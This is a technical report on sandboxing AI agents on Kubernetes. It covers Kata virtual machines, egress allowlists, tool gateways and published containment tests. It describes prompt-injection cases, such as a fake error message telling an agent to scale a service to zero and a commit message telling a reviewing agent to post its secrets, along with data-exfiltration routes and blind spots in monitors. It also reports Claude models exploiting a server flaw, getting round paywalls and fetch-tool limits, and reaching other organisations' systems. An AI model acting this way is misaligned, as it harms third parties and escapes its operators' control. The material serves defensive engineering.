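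Services that accept uploads are the hardest gap to close, because the operator has permitted them on purpose. NVIDIA warns that every allowed destination is a potential route for exfiltration. Winninger's allowlist includes GitHub and Hugging Face, where anyone can open an account and upload files. A hijacked agent could upload data through the attacker's account, so keeping the operator's passwords out of the sandbox would not prevent the leak. Allowing only read requests helps, but the path in a read request can still contain data.

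Some services on the allowlist can pass data to hosts that are not on it. For example, the public package proxy for the Go programming language fetches each package from the host specified in the package's name, so an agent can use it to send data to an unlisted domain. Ghosh states that the only remedy is a smaller allowlist. His system controls which hosts an agent may contact but does not check what the agent sends them.

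### Why the model endpoint may have to stay open

If the agent's loop runs in the sandbox, it has to send the model a prompt at every step, so no network policy can block that connection without stopping the agent. Podala Narasimha lists this connection among the remaining risks in his design, because anything in the agent's prompt goes to the model provider. To limit the risk, he relies on contracts with the provider, rules about where it stores data, and keeping sensitive material out of the prompt.

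If the sandbox can use the model provider's endpoint freely, an attacker with an account at that provider could have the agent send data with the attacker's key, and the data might then show up in that account's records. NVIDIA tells operators not to put a model provider's host on the allowlist because an agent could use a stolen or embedded key there. OpenShell instead gives the sandbox a special address, `inference.local`. The proxy intercepts requests to it, and the gateway adds the operator's key outside the sandbox, so the agent can use the model only through the operator's account.

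None of this is necessary if only the tool runs in the sandbox and the agent's loop, which makes the model calls, runs elsewhere. A sandbox that executes `pytest -q` and returns the output doesn't need to contact a model, so the operator can block the model endpoint along with all other network access. This is a strong reason to separate the loop from the tool. The tool's output can still carry data out of the sandbox, though. A hostile test could print a password it had found, and a hijacked agent could then pass the password to another tool that has network access.

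### Agents with live internet access

*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations in October 2026. It did so because Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) groups these actions into four categories: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form, working around restrictions to reach data behind a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to get around limits in its page-fetching tool. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

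An allowlist that left out these sites would have stopped most of this. The link-shortening case also suggests that checking only the address an agent requests is weaker than checking every connection that follows. When a sandboxed program follows a shortened link, an egress proxy checks the shortening service first and then the real destination.

The UK AI Security Institute has also stopped enabling internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests. Access used to be standard, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In nine of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations.

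In other cases the sandbox was supposed to be offline. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed some runs with internet access. The company later searched roughly 481 million transcripts.

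Testing the block beforehand takes much less effort. From inside a running sandbox, an operator can try to reach an outside website by name, a public numeric address, another pod, the metadata service and a DNS server. These attempts should all fail, and a connection to the permitted proxy should succeed. It is best to run this test automatically after every change to the cluster. Ghosh runs similar checks whenever his project's code changes. All 13 passed, including those for an unlisted site and the metadata address, but they are scripted, and no one has yet had a capable agent look for a way out.

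### Installing packages without the internet

The most common problem with denying network access is that an agent can't install software. OpenClaw's documentation lists failed package installations among the common problems with its no-network default. A coding agent that upgrades a library or tries a new testing tool will run into this several times a day.

Operators can allow access to public package sites. Ghosh's system has ready-made lists of these sites for Python, JavaScript and several others, and in one of his checks, a Python package was installed in about two seconds using such a list. This is convenient, but it lets the sandbox send requests to a server outside the operator's control, and some package sites also accept uploads.

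Another option is to put the packages in the container image beforehand. The sandbox then needs no network connection, and every run uses the same versions. This works well for a project whose dependencies rarely change, but when an agent needs a new package, somebody has to rebuild the image.

An internal mirror is a compromise between the two. The operator runs a server with copies of approved packages, and the network policy allows connections only to that server. The agent can install any package on the mirror, but the mirror's owner decides which versions to accept and can delay new releases until others have had time to find problems. Someone has to maintain the mirror, and its packages can still contain hostile code.

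The mirror should serve only packages it already holds. Many mirrors fetch a requested package from the public site if they don't have it, which sends the package's name out of the network. An agent could put data in that name, as it could in a name lookup. The mirror should also refuse uploads from sandboxes, because a hijacked agent could publish a harmful package for the next sandbox to install.

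## How do the sandbox and the gateway work together on one tool call?

Suppose an agent has changed the shopping-cart code in a Python project and asks to run the tests. The agent's loop runs in one pod and the gateway in another. The tests will run in a Kata virtual machine that exists only for this call. This setup combines Podala Narasimha's design with features of Agent Sandbox.

### One test run, from request to deletion

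1. The agent calls `run_command` with the list `["pytest", "-q"]`. The gateway authenticates the agent and its user, checks that the tool's description has not changed, and asks the policy engine for a decision. The list matches the allowlist, so the engine allows the call and the gateway logs it.
2. The gateway forwards the call to a tool server that has permission to request sandboxes. The server creates a SandboxClaim, and the controller assigns it a Kata pod from the warm pool. This takes a couple of seconds in Agent Sandbox's *Kata-Isolated Per-Owner Agent Warm Pool on AKS*.
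3. The pod's template has an empty list of egress rules, which blocks all outbound traffic, according to Agent Sandbox. Pods made from a template also get no service-account token unless the template asks for one. An administrator can forbid claims from adding environment variables, a common place for passwords.
4. The tool server copies the project into the pod through the router, the only source of incoming connections that the network policy permits. It leaves out files that usually contain credentials, such as `.env` files and private keys, as Ghosh's system does. The container image already includes the project's libraries, because the pod can't download them.
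5. A small web server in the virtual machine starts pytest as an unprivileged user. Two tests fail, and pytest prints the errors.
6. The output returns through the router and the tool server to the gateway, which limits its length and labels it as data from a tool. The agent reads the errors and corrects its code.
7. The tool server deletes the claim. Kubernetes then deletes the sandbox and its pod, including the copy of the project and any process still running, and the controller starts a replacement for the pool.

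If the tool server crashes before the last step, the sandbox keeps running, because Agent Sandbox sets no expiry time by default. The tool server should therefore put a shutdown time in every claim, so the controller deletes the pod even if the server doesn't.

This call returns only text. Some tools also need to return changed files, and a hijacked agent could use such a tool to alter the scripts that build and deploy the project. Ghosh's system saves the changes as a patch, then decides separately whether to write each file to the real project, requiring explicit consent for sensitive files.

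### The same call with a hostile test

Now suppose an attacker has added a test file to the project. The agent sends the same request, so the gateway allows it again, and the run goes the same way until pytest loads the file.

The hostile test first searches the environment variables and files for passwords. It finds none only because the operator and the tool server put none there. Neither the gateway nor the virtual machine would have hidden a password that was in the pod.

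Next, the test tries to post the project's source code to an outside server, query the cloud metadata service and connect to a database in the cluster. All three attempts fail because the node drops the packets after they leave the virtual machine. Podala Narasimha points out in his walkthrough of malicious generated code that this block also prevents the code from downloading a second program to continue the attack.

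The test then exploits a bug in the guest kernel and becomes root. It can now read and change everything in the virtual machine, but the virtual machine holds mostly a copy of the project that the tool server will soon delete. To reach the node, the attacker needs another flaw, in the virtual machine monitor or other host software. Podala Narasimha lists such a flaw as the remaining risk.

Finally, the test prints a fake error message with an instruction to scale the checkout service to zero. The sandbox doesn't block the message, because the tool is supposed to return output. The agent may follow the instruction despite the gateway's label. But if it tries to scale the service to zero, the gateway rejects the call because of its arguments.

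The test could also make pytest report that every test passed, and none of these layers would detect this. The agent might then open a pull request with broken code, which only a careful reviewer would catch.

The table extends this to other threats.

| Threat | Gateway | Kata virtual machine | Host network rules | No credentials in the sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden tool or argument | Refuses the call | No effect | No effect | Makes it harder to bypass the gateway |
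| Tool description changed after approval | Detects the change | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Hostile code in a permitted command | No effect | Confines the code | Limit its connections | Limits what it can steal |
| Kernel exploit aimed at the host | No effect | Blocks it unless host software also has a flaw | No effect | No effect |
| Source code sent to an outside server | No effect | No effect | Block the connection | No effect |
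| Direct connection to an internal database | No effect | No effect | Block the connection | Prevents login if the database requires one |
| Hidden instructions in tool output | Checks the calls that follow | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| False test results | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |

### Running the whole agent or only its tools in the sandbox

Red Hat studied more than 20 sandboxing products and found three arrangements. Some put the whole agent in the sandbox along with its tools. Others run the agent's loop on a separate platform and send each command to a disposable sandbox, as in the example above. The rest are add-ons for existing agents, where the agent keeps its credentials and sends only generated code to a sandbox.

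Red Hat recommends sandboxing the whole agent on developers' laptops and automated build systems, where the machine holds real credentials that the agent should never see. It recommends a separate loop with disposable sandboxes for production work and platforms with many customers. It considers the add-ons a reasonable start but advises companies to move on from them because they leave the agent's own process exposed.

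Running the agent and its tool calls in one virtual machine is simpler, and it limits the damage from bugs in the agent's own software. But a hostile test then shares that machine with the agent's loop, its conversation history and any keys it holds. If the test gains root access, it can make tool calls as the agent, although a gateway outside the virtual machine will still check them. The sandbox also needs a connection to the model, because the agent runs inside it.

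If only the tools are in the sandbox, the test can influence the agent only through its output, and the operator can block the sandbox's network access completely. This seems the better choice for a shell tool. The agent's loop still needs its own network restrictions.

### OpenClaw in a Kata virtual machine on Azure

OpenClaw has a central process, also called a gateway, that manages chat connections, credentials and permissions. Unlike the gateway in this report, it is part of the agent's own software. OpenClaw's documentation treats this process as trusted and describes running tools in a separate sandbox. Two guides for AKS, Microsoft's Kubernetes service, instead use AKS Pod Sandboxing to put the central process and the tools in one Kata virtual machine. Pod Sandboxing is now generally available, according to Kata Containers.

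Agent Sandbox's *OpenClaw on Kata Containers (AKS)* runs OpenClaw as a single sandbox with a 4 GiB memory limit, because the guest kernel kills the process if it has too little memory. To connect a model, the administrator puts the provider's API key in an environment variable in the sandbox, where a command run by the agent could probably read it. Deleting the sandbox doesn't delete the workspace's storage, so a harmful file left there would remain.

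jianshn (2026), in *Hardening OpenClaw on AKS*, a post on a Microsoft blog, runs two copies of OpenClaw with a shared workspace. An attacker who takes over one copy can therefore change files that the other uses. The post's configuration includes no network policy, yet the post says Kata makes lateral movement to other pods "impossible". That is wrong, because a script can connect to another pod over the network without escaping from its virtual machine.

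The post's isolation test is also weak. It looks for the node's Kubernetes files under the root directory of process 1, and the post takes their absence as proof of isolation. An ordinary container would normally pass too, because it has its own process 1. Comparing the pod's kernel version with the node's, as Agent Sandbox's guide does, gives much better evidence.

Both guides protect the node from OpenClaw, but they don't protect OpenClaw's credentials from the code it runs. OpenClaw's own "cloud workers" protect those credentials better. They run coding work on a temporary machine with credentials that expire after ten minutes, and send model requests through the central process. The machine has no long-lived key for the model, GitHub or the cloud account.

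### Enforcement inside and outside the guest

An attacker who becomes root in the guest, as CVE-2026-24834 allowed, can switch off any check that runs there, but can't change a rule in the host kernel or a gateway in another pod without first escaping the virtual machine.

According to NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works*, OpenShell stores policies in a gateway outside the sandbox and enforces them through a supervisor inside it. NVIDIA's *Kubernetes Sandbox Topology* explains that the supervisor runs in the agent's container. That container needs powerful capabilities, including control of network settings, though the supervisor starts the agent with fewer privileges. Microsoft states that even a privileged Kata container on AKS gets root only in its guest VM, so these capabilities don't extend to the node.

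But Kata puts the supervisor and the agent in the same virtual machine, so OpenShell's proxy shares a guest kernel with the code it restricts. Red Hat (2026) warns that a kernel exploit could corrupt such a proxy's code in memory, and that every security tool sharing a kernel with its workload has this problem. The supervisor receives credentials from the gateway and adds them to permitted requests. The agent's process never holds them, but an attacker with root in the guest could probably read them from the supervisor's memory.

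However, some checks have to stay in the guest. OpenShell's rules for individual programs depend on the supervisor, because the host receives only packets from the virtual machine and can't determine which program sent them. An operator can keep OpenShell's proxy for these rules and add a host network policy that permits only the same destinations. An attacker who disabled the proxy could then reach those destinations from any program, but no others.

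### What a monitor on the host can see

Any system-call monitor that runs on the node, including Tetragon, misses what code does inside a Kata guest. *Ant Group's Cloud Workload Protection Platform (Ant CWPP)*, from Kata Containers, confirms that the host cannot observe new processes, file changes or system calls inside the guest.

Ant Group solves this with eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, checked programs inside the kernel. A security program on each node loads these programs into the guest kernels, where they record events and can block a process, file change or connection. Each virtual machine can have its own policy, and a faulty rule should affect only that guest. An attacker who controls the guest kernel could still disable the programs, so their records need to leave the guest immediately.

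Operators should also check whether their commercial monitoring supports Kata, because they could lose that monitoring without realising it when they move agents from ordinary containers. Microsoft's *Pod Sandboxing (preview) with Azure Kubernetes Service (AKS)* says that Microsoft Defender for Containers doesn't assess Kata pods. That guide predates Pod Sandboxing's general release, but Microsoft repeats the limitation in its documentation for confidential containers.

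### Conditions for the pairing to hold

The sandbox and gateway work together only if the agent cannot bypass the gateway, a failed component blocks tool calls, credentials stay outside the sandbox, and the layers' rules are consistent.

In Podala Narasimha's design, the agent's pod cannot connect to the Kubernetes API. It has to go through the gateway to tool servers that hold the cluster's credentials. An operator can therefore stop an agent by revoking its identity and closing its gateway sessions, even if its pod keeps running.

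A network rule can easily leave another route open by mistake. In Kubernetes, a rule that specifies a port but no destination permits connections to that port anywhere. Agent Sandbox's warm-pool example has such a rule for outbound connections on port 443. The Kubernetes API normally uses that port, so the pod can probably reach it, along with any HTTPS website, even though Agent Sandbox's guide says the rule blocks the API.

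When a component fails, it is usually safest for the call to fail too. If a request to OpenClaw specifies a sandbox but the operator hasn't configured one, OpenClaw returns an error instead of running the command on the host. Agent Sandbox's admission policy rejects any sandbox without the required isolation. If the sandbox came from a claim, the error appears in the controller's log, so the tool server needs a time limit to avoid waiting forever.

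NVIDIA's supervisor keeps its last working settings when it can't fetch new ones. This lets agents continue through an outage, but any permission an operator revokes during that time stays in force. Ghosh's system is stricter and stops the sandbox if it can't save a required record.

Podala Narasimha also keeps credentials out of tool results. Some code, such as a test that calls a paid service, needs a credential. For this code, Ghosh's system gives the virtual machine a placeholder. A proxy on the host machine replaces the placeholder with the real credential in one header, and only in requests to approved hosts. The proxy also removes the real credential from responses. Hostile code can't take the credential for later use, but it can still use it while the sandbox runs, so the credential should have few permissions.

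The gateway and the cluster also need consistent rules. Podala Narasimha deliberately repeats some gateway rules, including the ban on scaling to zero, in an admission policy at the Kubernetes API. His sample policy applies only to accounts in the `agents` namespace, but in his architecture a tool server in another namespace makes changes to the cluster with its own account, so the policy as printed would not check them. He does call for rules that cover both kinds of account when he describes the architecture. An operator can find such gaps by sending a forbidden request directly from the tool server and checking whether the API rejects it.

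### Podala Narasimha's seven layers

The gateway and the sandbox are two of the seven technical layers in Podala Narasimha's framework for agents on Kubernetes.

| Layer | Main controls | Role in the test run |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Separate accounts for agents, limited by the user's permissions | Identifies the agent and its user |
| Authorisation and admission | Kubernetes permissions and rules about changes | Limits what the tool server can create |
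| Execution isolation | gVisor or Kata | Confines pytest |
| Network | No connections by default | Blocks outbound traffic |
| Tool mediation | Gateway and policy engine | Checks the command |
| Data and secrets | Credentials on tool servers, redacted logs, controls on agent memory | Keeps passwords out of the pod |
| Runtime detection | System-call monitors, audit logs and a way to shut agents down | Looks for suspicious behaviour |

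Approvals, spending limits and limits on autonomy apply across all seven layers.

The data layer includes the defence he considers the strongest available against hidden instructions, which divides the work between two agents. The first reads untrusted text but has only read-only tools and no outbound network access. The second plans the actions and sees only a structured summary from the first. If the first agent read the fake error message from the hostile test, it could report that two tests had failed without passing on the instruction to scale down the checkout service. The summary could still be false, and the second agent would lose some detail that might help it fix the code.

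Podala Narasimha compares the layers with ten types of threat and finds that at least two layers help against each. This is his own assessment, and he reports no measurements of attack success, delay or cost. He lists isolation and runtime detection as the two main defences against code that tries to escape, but Kata weakens runtime detection because a monitor on the node can't see inside a Kata guest. He proposes testing each layer by disabling the layers above it and checking whether it prevents the harm alone.

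### When layers fail together

Two layers give much less protection than they seem to if the same mistake can disable both. Suppose a gateway rule and an admission policy both forbid agents to scale a service to zero. The gateway misses 1 in 20 forbidden requests, and the policy misses 1 in 100. If their failures are independent, 1 in 2,000 forbidden requests gets past both (1/20 × 1/100).

Now suppose the operator generates both rules from the same file, and an error in that file disables both for 1 in 200 requests. The two layers otherwise fail independently at the same rates. The chance that both miss a request is then:

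1/200 + (199/200 × 1/2,000) ≈ 0.0055

This is about 1 in 182, or eleven times the original figure. Most of the risk now comes from errors in the shared file. Halving their rate would reduce joint failures by about 45%, while halving the gateway's own miss rate would reduce them by less than 5%.

Kata and the host's network rules can also fail together, because both depend on the node. An attacker who escapes from the virtual machine and becomes root on the node can remove those rules, and can also take over the gateway if it runs on the same node. It is therefore safer to run the gateway and tool servers on separate nodes, and to have a firewall outside the node block unexpected connections.

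Multiplying the miss rates makes sense only when both layers address the same threat. Suppose the hostile test tries to send source code to an outside server, and the network rules fail to block 1 in 100 attempts. The gateway has already allowed `pytest -q` and never checks the connection, so it misses every attempt and the combined miss rate stays at 1 in 100. Multiplying by the gateway's 1-in-20 miss rate for forbidden scaling requests would give 1 in 2,000, which understates the risk by a factor of 20. Red Hat (2026) compares Kata and OpenShell on four threats and finds that only one of them helps against each threat, so multiplying their miss rates would be wrong for all four.

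## What do tests of the combination show?

Red Hat ran the most direct test of the combination in July 2026, when it tried two attacks on three copies of one coding agent. Kata protected one copy, OpenShell protected another, and the third had both. Only the third copy withstood both attacks. Red Hat had a stake in the result because it sells the Kata half and recommends running the two together, but it published its deployment files and attack scripts so that others could repeat the test.

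### Three pods and two attacks

Red Hat deployed three pods on OpenShift 4.21, its Kubernetes product. All three ran the same container image with the coding agent OpenCode and used the same copy of the Gemma4-31b model on a server in the cluster. The first pod ran in a Kata virtual machine with no outbound filtering. The second ran in an OpenShell sandbox under runc, so it shared the host's kernel. The third ran an OpenShell sandbox inside a Kata virtual machine. OpenShell's policy allowed connections only to the model server.

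Red Hat adapted one attack, an attempt to leak secrets, from research that Microsoft published in June 2026. A patch adds a harmless health check to a web application, but its commit message contains fake instructions for the reviewing agent to collect its environment variables, which often include API keys, and post them to a "compliance dashboard". The address actually belonged to a small web server in the same namespace, which logged everything it received. Red Hat ran the command that a fooled agent would have run, directly inside each pod, and did not ask the agent to review the patch.

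The other attack used Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431), the kernel bug that let ordinary users become root. The bug lets a process with read-only access to a file change the copy in the kernel's page cache, four bytes at a time. Under runc, containers started from the same image share these cached copies, so a change in one container can appear in another. An attacker could alter a library that a neighbouring container is about to load. The file on disk doesn't change, so a disk scan doesn't detect the alteration. Red Hat's version of the attack changed only a harmless text file containing the word "INTACT".

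To check whether damage to a file in the attacked pod had spread, Red Hat started a second pod from the same image on the same node, under runc, and read the file there. It cleared the host's page cache between tests so that one test could not affect the next.

| Attack | Kata only | OpenShell only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post environment variables to the listener | Leaked. The listener logged all of them. | Blocked. The proxy refused the connection. | Blocked. The proxy refused the connection. |
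| Change a cached file shared between containers | Contained. The file stayed intact in both pods. | Escaped. The second pod read the changed file. | Contained. The file stayed intact in both pods. |

OpenShell's file rules, system-call filter and proxy were all active when the kernel attack succeeded against it. Red Hat labels that result "host compromised", which slightly overstates the evidence. In the test, the attack let one container change what another container reads, but it did not take control of the node. The label is still a reasonable warning, since the same bug can give an attacker root. *USN-8289-2* (2026), Ubuntu's security notice for its NVIDIA version of Linux, uses more cautious wording and describes the bug as a way to gain privileges "or possibly escape a container".

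### What the leak results measure

Red Hat ran the commands itself, so the test measures containment, not how often Gemma would follow the fake instructions. This was the right choice for testing a sandbox, which is meant to limit the damage after the model has been fooled. However, nobody can use the results to estimate how often the full attack would succeed. Red Hat included the malicious patch in its published files for anyone who wants to try it.

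Each cell in the table reports one outcome, which demonstrates that the result can occur but doesn't measure how often. Repeating the same request a hundred times would add little, because a proxy that refuses a destination once will normally refuse it every time. The uncertainty is about how the system would handle other attacks. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of attacks get through, an evaluator would need to test about 300 different attacks, drawn at random from those the system will face, and find that all of them are blocked (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). No one has such a sample, and an attacker would not choose attacks at random.

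The Kata-only pod was also almost certain to leak, because nothing filtered its traffic. A default-deny NetworkPolicy would probably have stopped the same request, since the listener was another pod in the cluster. The comparison therefore shows the value of controlling outbound connections, but is weak evidence of whether OpenShell does it better than other tools. A fourth pod with Kata and an ordinary network policy would have helped to separate OpenShell's effect from that of ordinary network filtering.

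Red Hat's test did not cover OpenShell's checks on individual programs and requests. It allowed only one destination, inside the cluster, which is about the easiest allowlist to enforce. A working coding agent usually also needs package sites and a code-hosting service, and an attacker could try to send the environment variables through one of them. Red Hat did not test for leaks through a permitted destination.

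### Why the kernel attack failed under Kata

The kernel attack failed inside the guest, rather than at the edge of the virtual machine, and the text file in the guest never changed. Red Hat attributes this to virtio-fs, which supplied the container's files and, according to the company, left the attack with no valid target in the page cache.

That explanation is plausible, but the test doesn't rule out others. Red Hat does not say which kernel version the guest ran. A guest kernel with the fix, or one built without the faulty code, would have produced the same output. An evaluator could check by running the same attack against a file on the guest's own disk. If that file changed while the second pod's copy stayed intact, the test would show a virtual machine containing a working kernel exploit.

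There are good reasons to expect that result. E2B, a company that runs agent sandboxes on Firecracker, points out that an attacker would have to escape Firecracker as well as exploit the kernel bug. E2B is describing its own product, but its argument follows from how virtual machines work.

Kata can stop one exploit and still be vulnerable to another. CVE-2026-47243, a guest-to-host escape, went through virtio-fs, the component that Red Hat credits with stopping Copy Fail. The escape affected only one Kata configuration, and a test that uses a single kernel exploit would not have found it.

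### Blocking a write and hiding a read

Red Hat writes that virtio-fs does not share the host's page cache with the guest. This seems to contradict a result from Abudraham and colleagues. They ran Kata with virtio-fs and used timing to detect one sandbox's file reads from inside another, through the host's page cache.

Both findings can be true because they concern different kinds of access. Virtiofsd reads a file through the host's page cache and sends the guest a copy of the data, so a bug that corrupts cached pages in the guest changes only the guest's copy. But the host responds faster when the data is already in its cache, and a program in the guest can measure the difference.

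A guest can touch the host's page cache through an ordinary read, even though it can't overwrite it, so Red Hat overstates its result when it says in the first part of its report that the attack never touched that cache. Virtio-fs protects an operator against this kind of corruption but not against a neighbour who watches access times. Red Hat didn't run its kernel attack with the block-storage settings that remove the timing leak. With those settings, its explanation for why the attack failed would not apply, and the operator would depend on the guest having a separate kernel and cache.

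### Is a hypervisor necessary?

Multikernel, which has a commercial interest in the question, argued in April 2026 that most of the harm agents do comes from error, and that a policy can prevent errors without a hypervisor. This is partly right. If the agent had valid access, a virtual machine would not have prevented the accidents that Anthropic logged, such as deleted code branches, but a rule could have blocked the commands. In Red Hat's test, too, OpenShell stopped the leak without help from Kata.

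The kernel attack got past the OpenShell-only pod's policies even though they were switched on, which is the best evidence against the rest of the argument. An agent is unlikely to exploit a kernel bug by accident, but it may install a package or run a test containing code written to exploit one. Attacks can be a greater risk than errors, even when they are far less common, if a single attack exposes every other customer on the server.

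Red Hat overstates its case here, however, because software above the kernel could have stopped this particular attack. Red Hat says that OpenShell could not have blocked the part of the kernel that Copy Fail abuses, because encryption libraries and other programs need it. But according to Docker, a host with an unpatched kernel is not exposed if it runs version 29.4.3 or later of Docker Engine, the company's container software. Red Hat's own bulletin on the bug, *RHSB-2026-002 Cryptographic Subsystem Privilege Escalation* (2026), also lists settings that turn the affected code off when a machine starts, and warns that they may affect performance. *CVE-2026-31431* (Obenour, 2026) quotes the kernel developer Eric Biggers, who did not think programs should keep using the interface at all.

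Somebody first has to know what to block. The faulty code had been in Linux since 2017. A researcher reported it privately on 23 March 2026, and the developers fixed the main version of the kernel on 1 April. Red Hat learned of the bug on 22 April and rated it only "moderate". A working exploit became public on 29 April, and Red Hat released its first fix on 4 May. During those five days, Red Hat customers who ran containers directly on an affected kernel had to rely on workarounds. Ubuntu's notice for its NVIDIA systems, which many AI workloads use, is dated 25 May.

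A virtual machine helps during such a gap, and before anyone has found the bug, because its protection doesn't depend on knowing which part of the kernel is faulty. Multikernel's argument is therefore strongest for an agent that works only with trusted text and code on a machine not shared with other customers, and weak for an agent that runs whatever it downloads.

### The attack that Red Hat did not try

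Red Hat launched its two attacks separately. A real attacker could combine them by first taking over the guest kernel and then sending the data out. This test doesn't show whether the pod with both protections would have withstood that.

The Kata-only result suggests that the two protections together might not have stopped an attacker with root in the guest. In the pod with both, OpenShell ran inside the virtual machine, so the attacker could have switched off its proxy, leaving the pod in much the same state as the Kata-only pod, which leaked everything. Copy Fail could not have given the attacker root, since it failed in the guest, but another kernel bug might have. Only a rule outside the virtual machine could then have blocked the attacker from reaching the listener, and Red Hat's account doesn't mention one.

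OpenShell has had serious bugs too. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-65093* (2026) lists an escape from OpenShell's sandbox that affects versions up to 0.0.33 and scores 9.9 out of 10 for severity. It became public in August, a month after the test. NVD's *CVE-2026-65085* records another bug that could disclose information through the proxy that handles model requests. Red Hat does not say which OpenShell version it used. Code that escaped from OpenShell inside a Kata virtual machine would reach the guest and not the host, which is an advantage of running both, but it might get past the outbound filter.

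*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi et al., 2026) starts from this combined attack. The system, from Imperial College London and Microsoft, runs the agent in one virtual machine and OpenShell's supervisor in another. The agent's machine has no network card or disk of its own, only a socket device and a file-system device. The supervisor's machine operates both. If an attacker gains root in the agent's machine, every file access and outbound connection still has to pass the supervisor's checks. Real credentials stay in the supervisor's machine, and the agent gets only placeholders.

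The design also assumes that the host may be hostile. It relies on Arm's version of confidential computing. No commercial processor with that technology was available, so the researchers emulated it on a small development board.

They then ran OpenClaw on 12 tasks, six times each, with OpenShell in one virtual machine and again with it split across two. The average task took 7% longer with the split, 91.4 seconds instead of 85.7, but most of that time was spent waiting for the model. Local tool calls, which better show how much the split slows the agent's work, took 23% longer, 1.28 seconds instead of 1.04. The tasks varied between runs, and those that mainly used the disk finished 4% sooner with the split, apparently because the agent happened to take fewer steps. The researchers did not check whether the agent's answers were correct.

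Logging the agent's actions to a remote service, where nobody can alter the records, raised the average to 95.0 seconds. Each new encrypted connection waited about a quarter of a second for the service to store its record, while file accesses did not wait. If an attacker later took over the supervisor's machine as well, the earlier records would survive, apart from a few seconds of file accesses, name lookups and unencrypted requests.

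These are measurements of speed. Abdollahi and colleagues argue that the design is secure but report no test attacks on the prototype. Their argument depends on the supervisor's machine handling hostile requests correctly, since it now has to interpret whatever the agent's machine sends. An operator using Kata can apply the same principle on ordinary hardware by running a proxy in a separate pod, backed by host network rules, but must still trust the host.

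### Testing a sandbox without a network card

Ghosh tested more routes out of a sandbox than Red Hat did, but he used Firecracker instead of Kata. He ran 13 scripted checks on a real virtual machine with the real proxy. They took 28.5 seconds in total, including downloading the image and starting the machine.

Four checks cover commands, including one in which the system refuses a command that would shut down the program that approves actions. Four cover the network, including one that confirms a package installation still works. Two confirm that the proxy replaces a credential's placeholder in the permitted header and blocks it in another. The remaining three test which files enter the sandbox and how changes come back out. A separate test confirms that the system will not start without the program that approves and signs its records.

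The checks for permitted actions are as useful as those for attacks, because a sandbox that blocks everything would pass a test made only of attacks. But each check covers only one representative case, and none includes a kernel exploit or an escape from the virtual machine. Ghosh also runs Firecracker without its jailer, an extra layer that confines the monitor on the host. His results support the design of the outbound controls but provide little evidence about the strength of the virtual machine.

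Ghosh also wrote 15 fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of malformed inputs to see whether it breaks a stated rule. They tested the code that reads data from the sandbox or from outside servers, and found nine more bugs, six of them in the outbound proxy. In the most serious, a malformed web address inside an encrypted connection could have caused the proxy to send a real credential to another site while logging only the approved one. Another bug could have shown a credential to the sandbox if an outside server repeated it in an unusual kind of response. Ghosh fixed all nine.

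Red Hat's single, well-formed request would not have revealed bugs like these. They are a reason to be careful about using the word "blocked" in any proxy test, including one that operators run on their own cluster.

Ghosh also published a signed record of one session, with seven commands typed by a person and 39 connections. Anyone can check whether the record was changed after it was signed. But the program that signed it ran under the same user account as the rest of the system, so the signature doesn't show that the record was accurate to begin with.

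*SideKernel* (2026), a paper about a virtual-machine sandbox for coding agents on macOS, describes its security argument as "architectural" and leaves the comparison with macOS's own policy-based sandbox to a future study.

The main gap in these tests is the lack of an attacker that adapts. Red Hat and Ghosh both used fixed commands, but a capable agent whose command was refused could read the error message, study the sandbox and try something else. Ghosh proposes to put such agents in his system, tell them to get data or a key out, and record what they try and where the system stops them. The same experiment on a Kata pod could include the combined attack that Red Hat left out. Some agents could start as root in the guest so that they wouldn't have to find a kernel bug first.

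## What does the pairing cost, and when is a lighter sandbox enough?

A new Kata sandbox takes about two seconds to start, and a gateway check usually takes less than a tenth of a second, so the pairing barely slows a long task. The bigger demands are memory, suitable hardware, and the upkeep of a second kernel and a set of rules. Some tools don't need this much protection.

### Start-up time

*Goldilocks Isolation* (2025), a paper about Edera's rival runtime, reports full container startup times of 1.9 seconds for Kata, 2.4 for Firecracker, 0.68 for gVisor and 0.57 for Docker, with the image already on the server.

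Shorter advertised startup times often cover less of the startup process. Firecracker's advertised boot time of under 125 milliseconds includes the virtual machine but not the container. Kubernetes also adds a delay. In Edera's *Faster Than runc*, ordinary runc pods on Amazon's Kubernetes service, EKS, took 1.0 to 1.4 seconds from creation to ready, even with images downloaded in advance.

Kata 4.0, released on 22 July 2026, may start faster. Vancsa lists quicker starts among the benefits of the new Rust runtime but gives no figures. Three weeks before the release, *Open Source for the AI Era* (Price, 2026) advertised a conference talk on launching sandboxes from a template in under 100 milliseconds. The post doesn't specify the hardware or whether the time includes starting the container. There seems to be no published measurement yet, so two seconds is a safer figure for planning.

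Fetching a container's image can take far longer than booting. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)*, started 8,192 ordinary containers across ten servers. This took more than 60 minutes when each server downloaded complete images, and about 35 minutes when it fetched only the parts that programs read. In a separate sample, programs read only 4% to 13% of the data in their images. *SpecBox* (2026) points out that after a fast boot, an agent may still have to wait for the sandbox to attach its files and list its MCP tools.

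### The delay from a policy check

Evaluating the rules takes almost no time. *AgentWall* (2026) reports an average of 0.2 milliseconds on macOS. The decision logic in *Agent Control Protocol* (2026) takes less than a microsecond, although looking up stored facts about a session can take up to 5 milliseconds more. In *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (2026), which simulated 10,000 agent runs, a check took a median of 12.4 milliseconds, including 6.8 milliseconds for Open Policy Agent.

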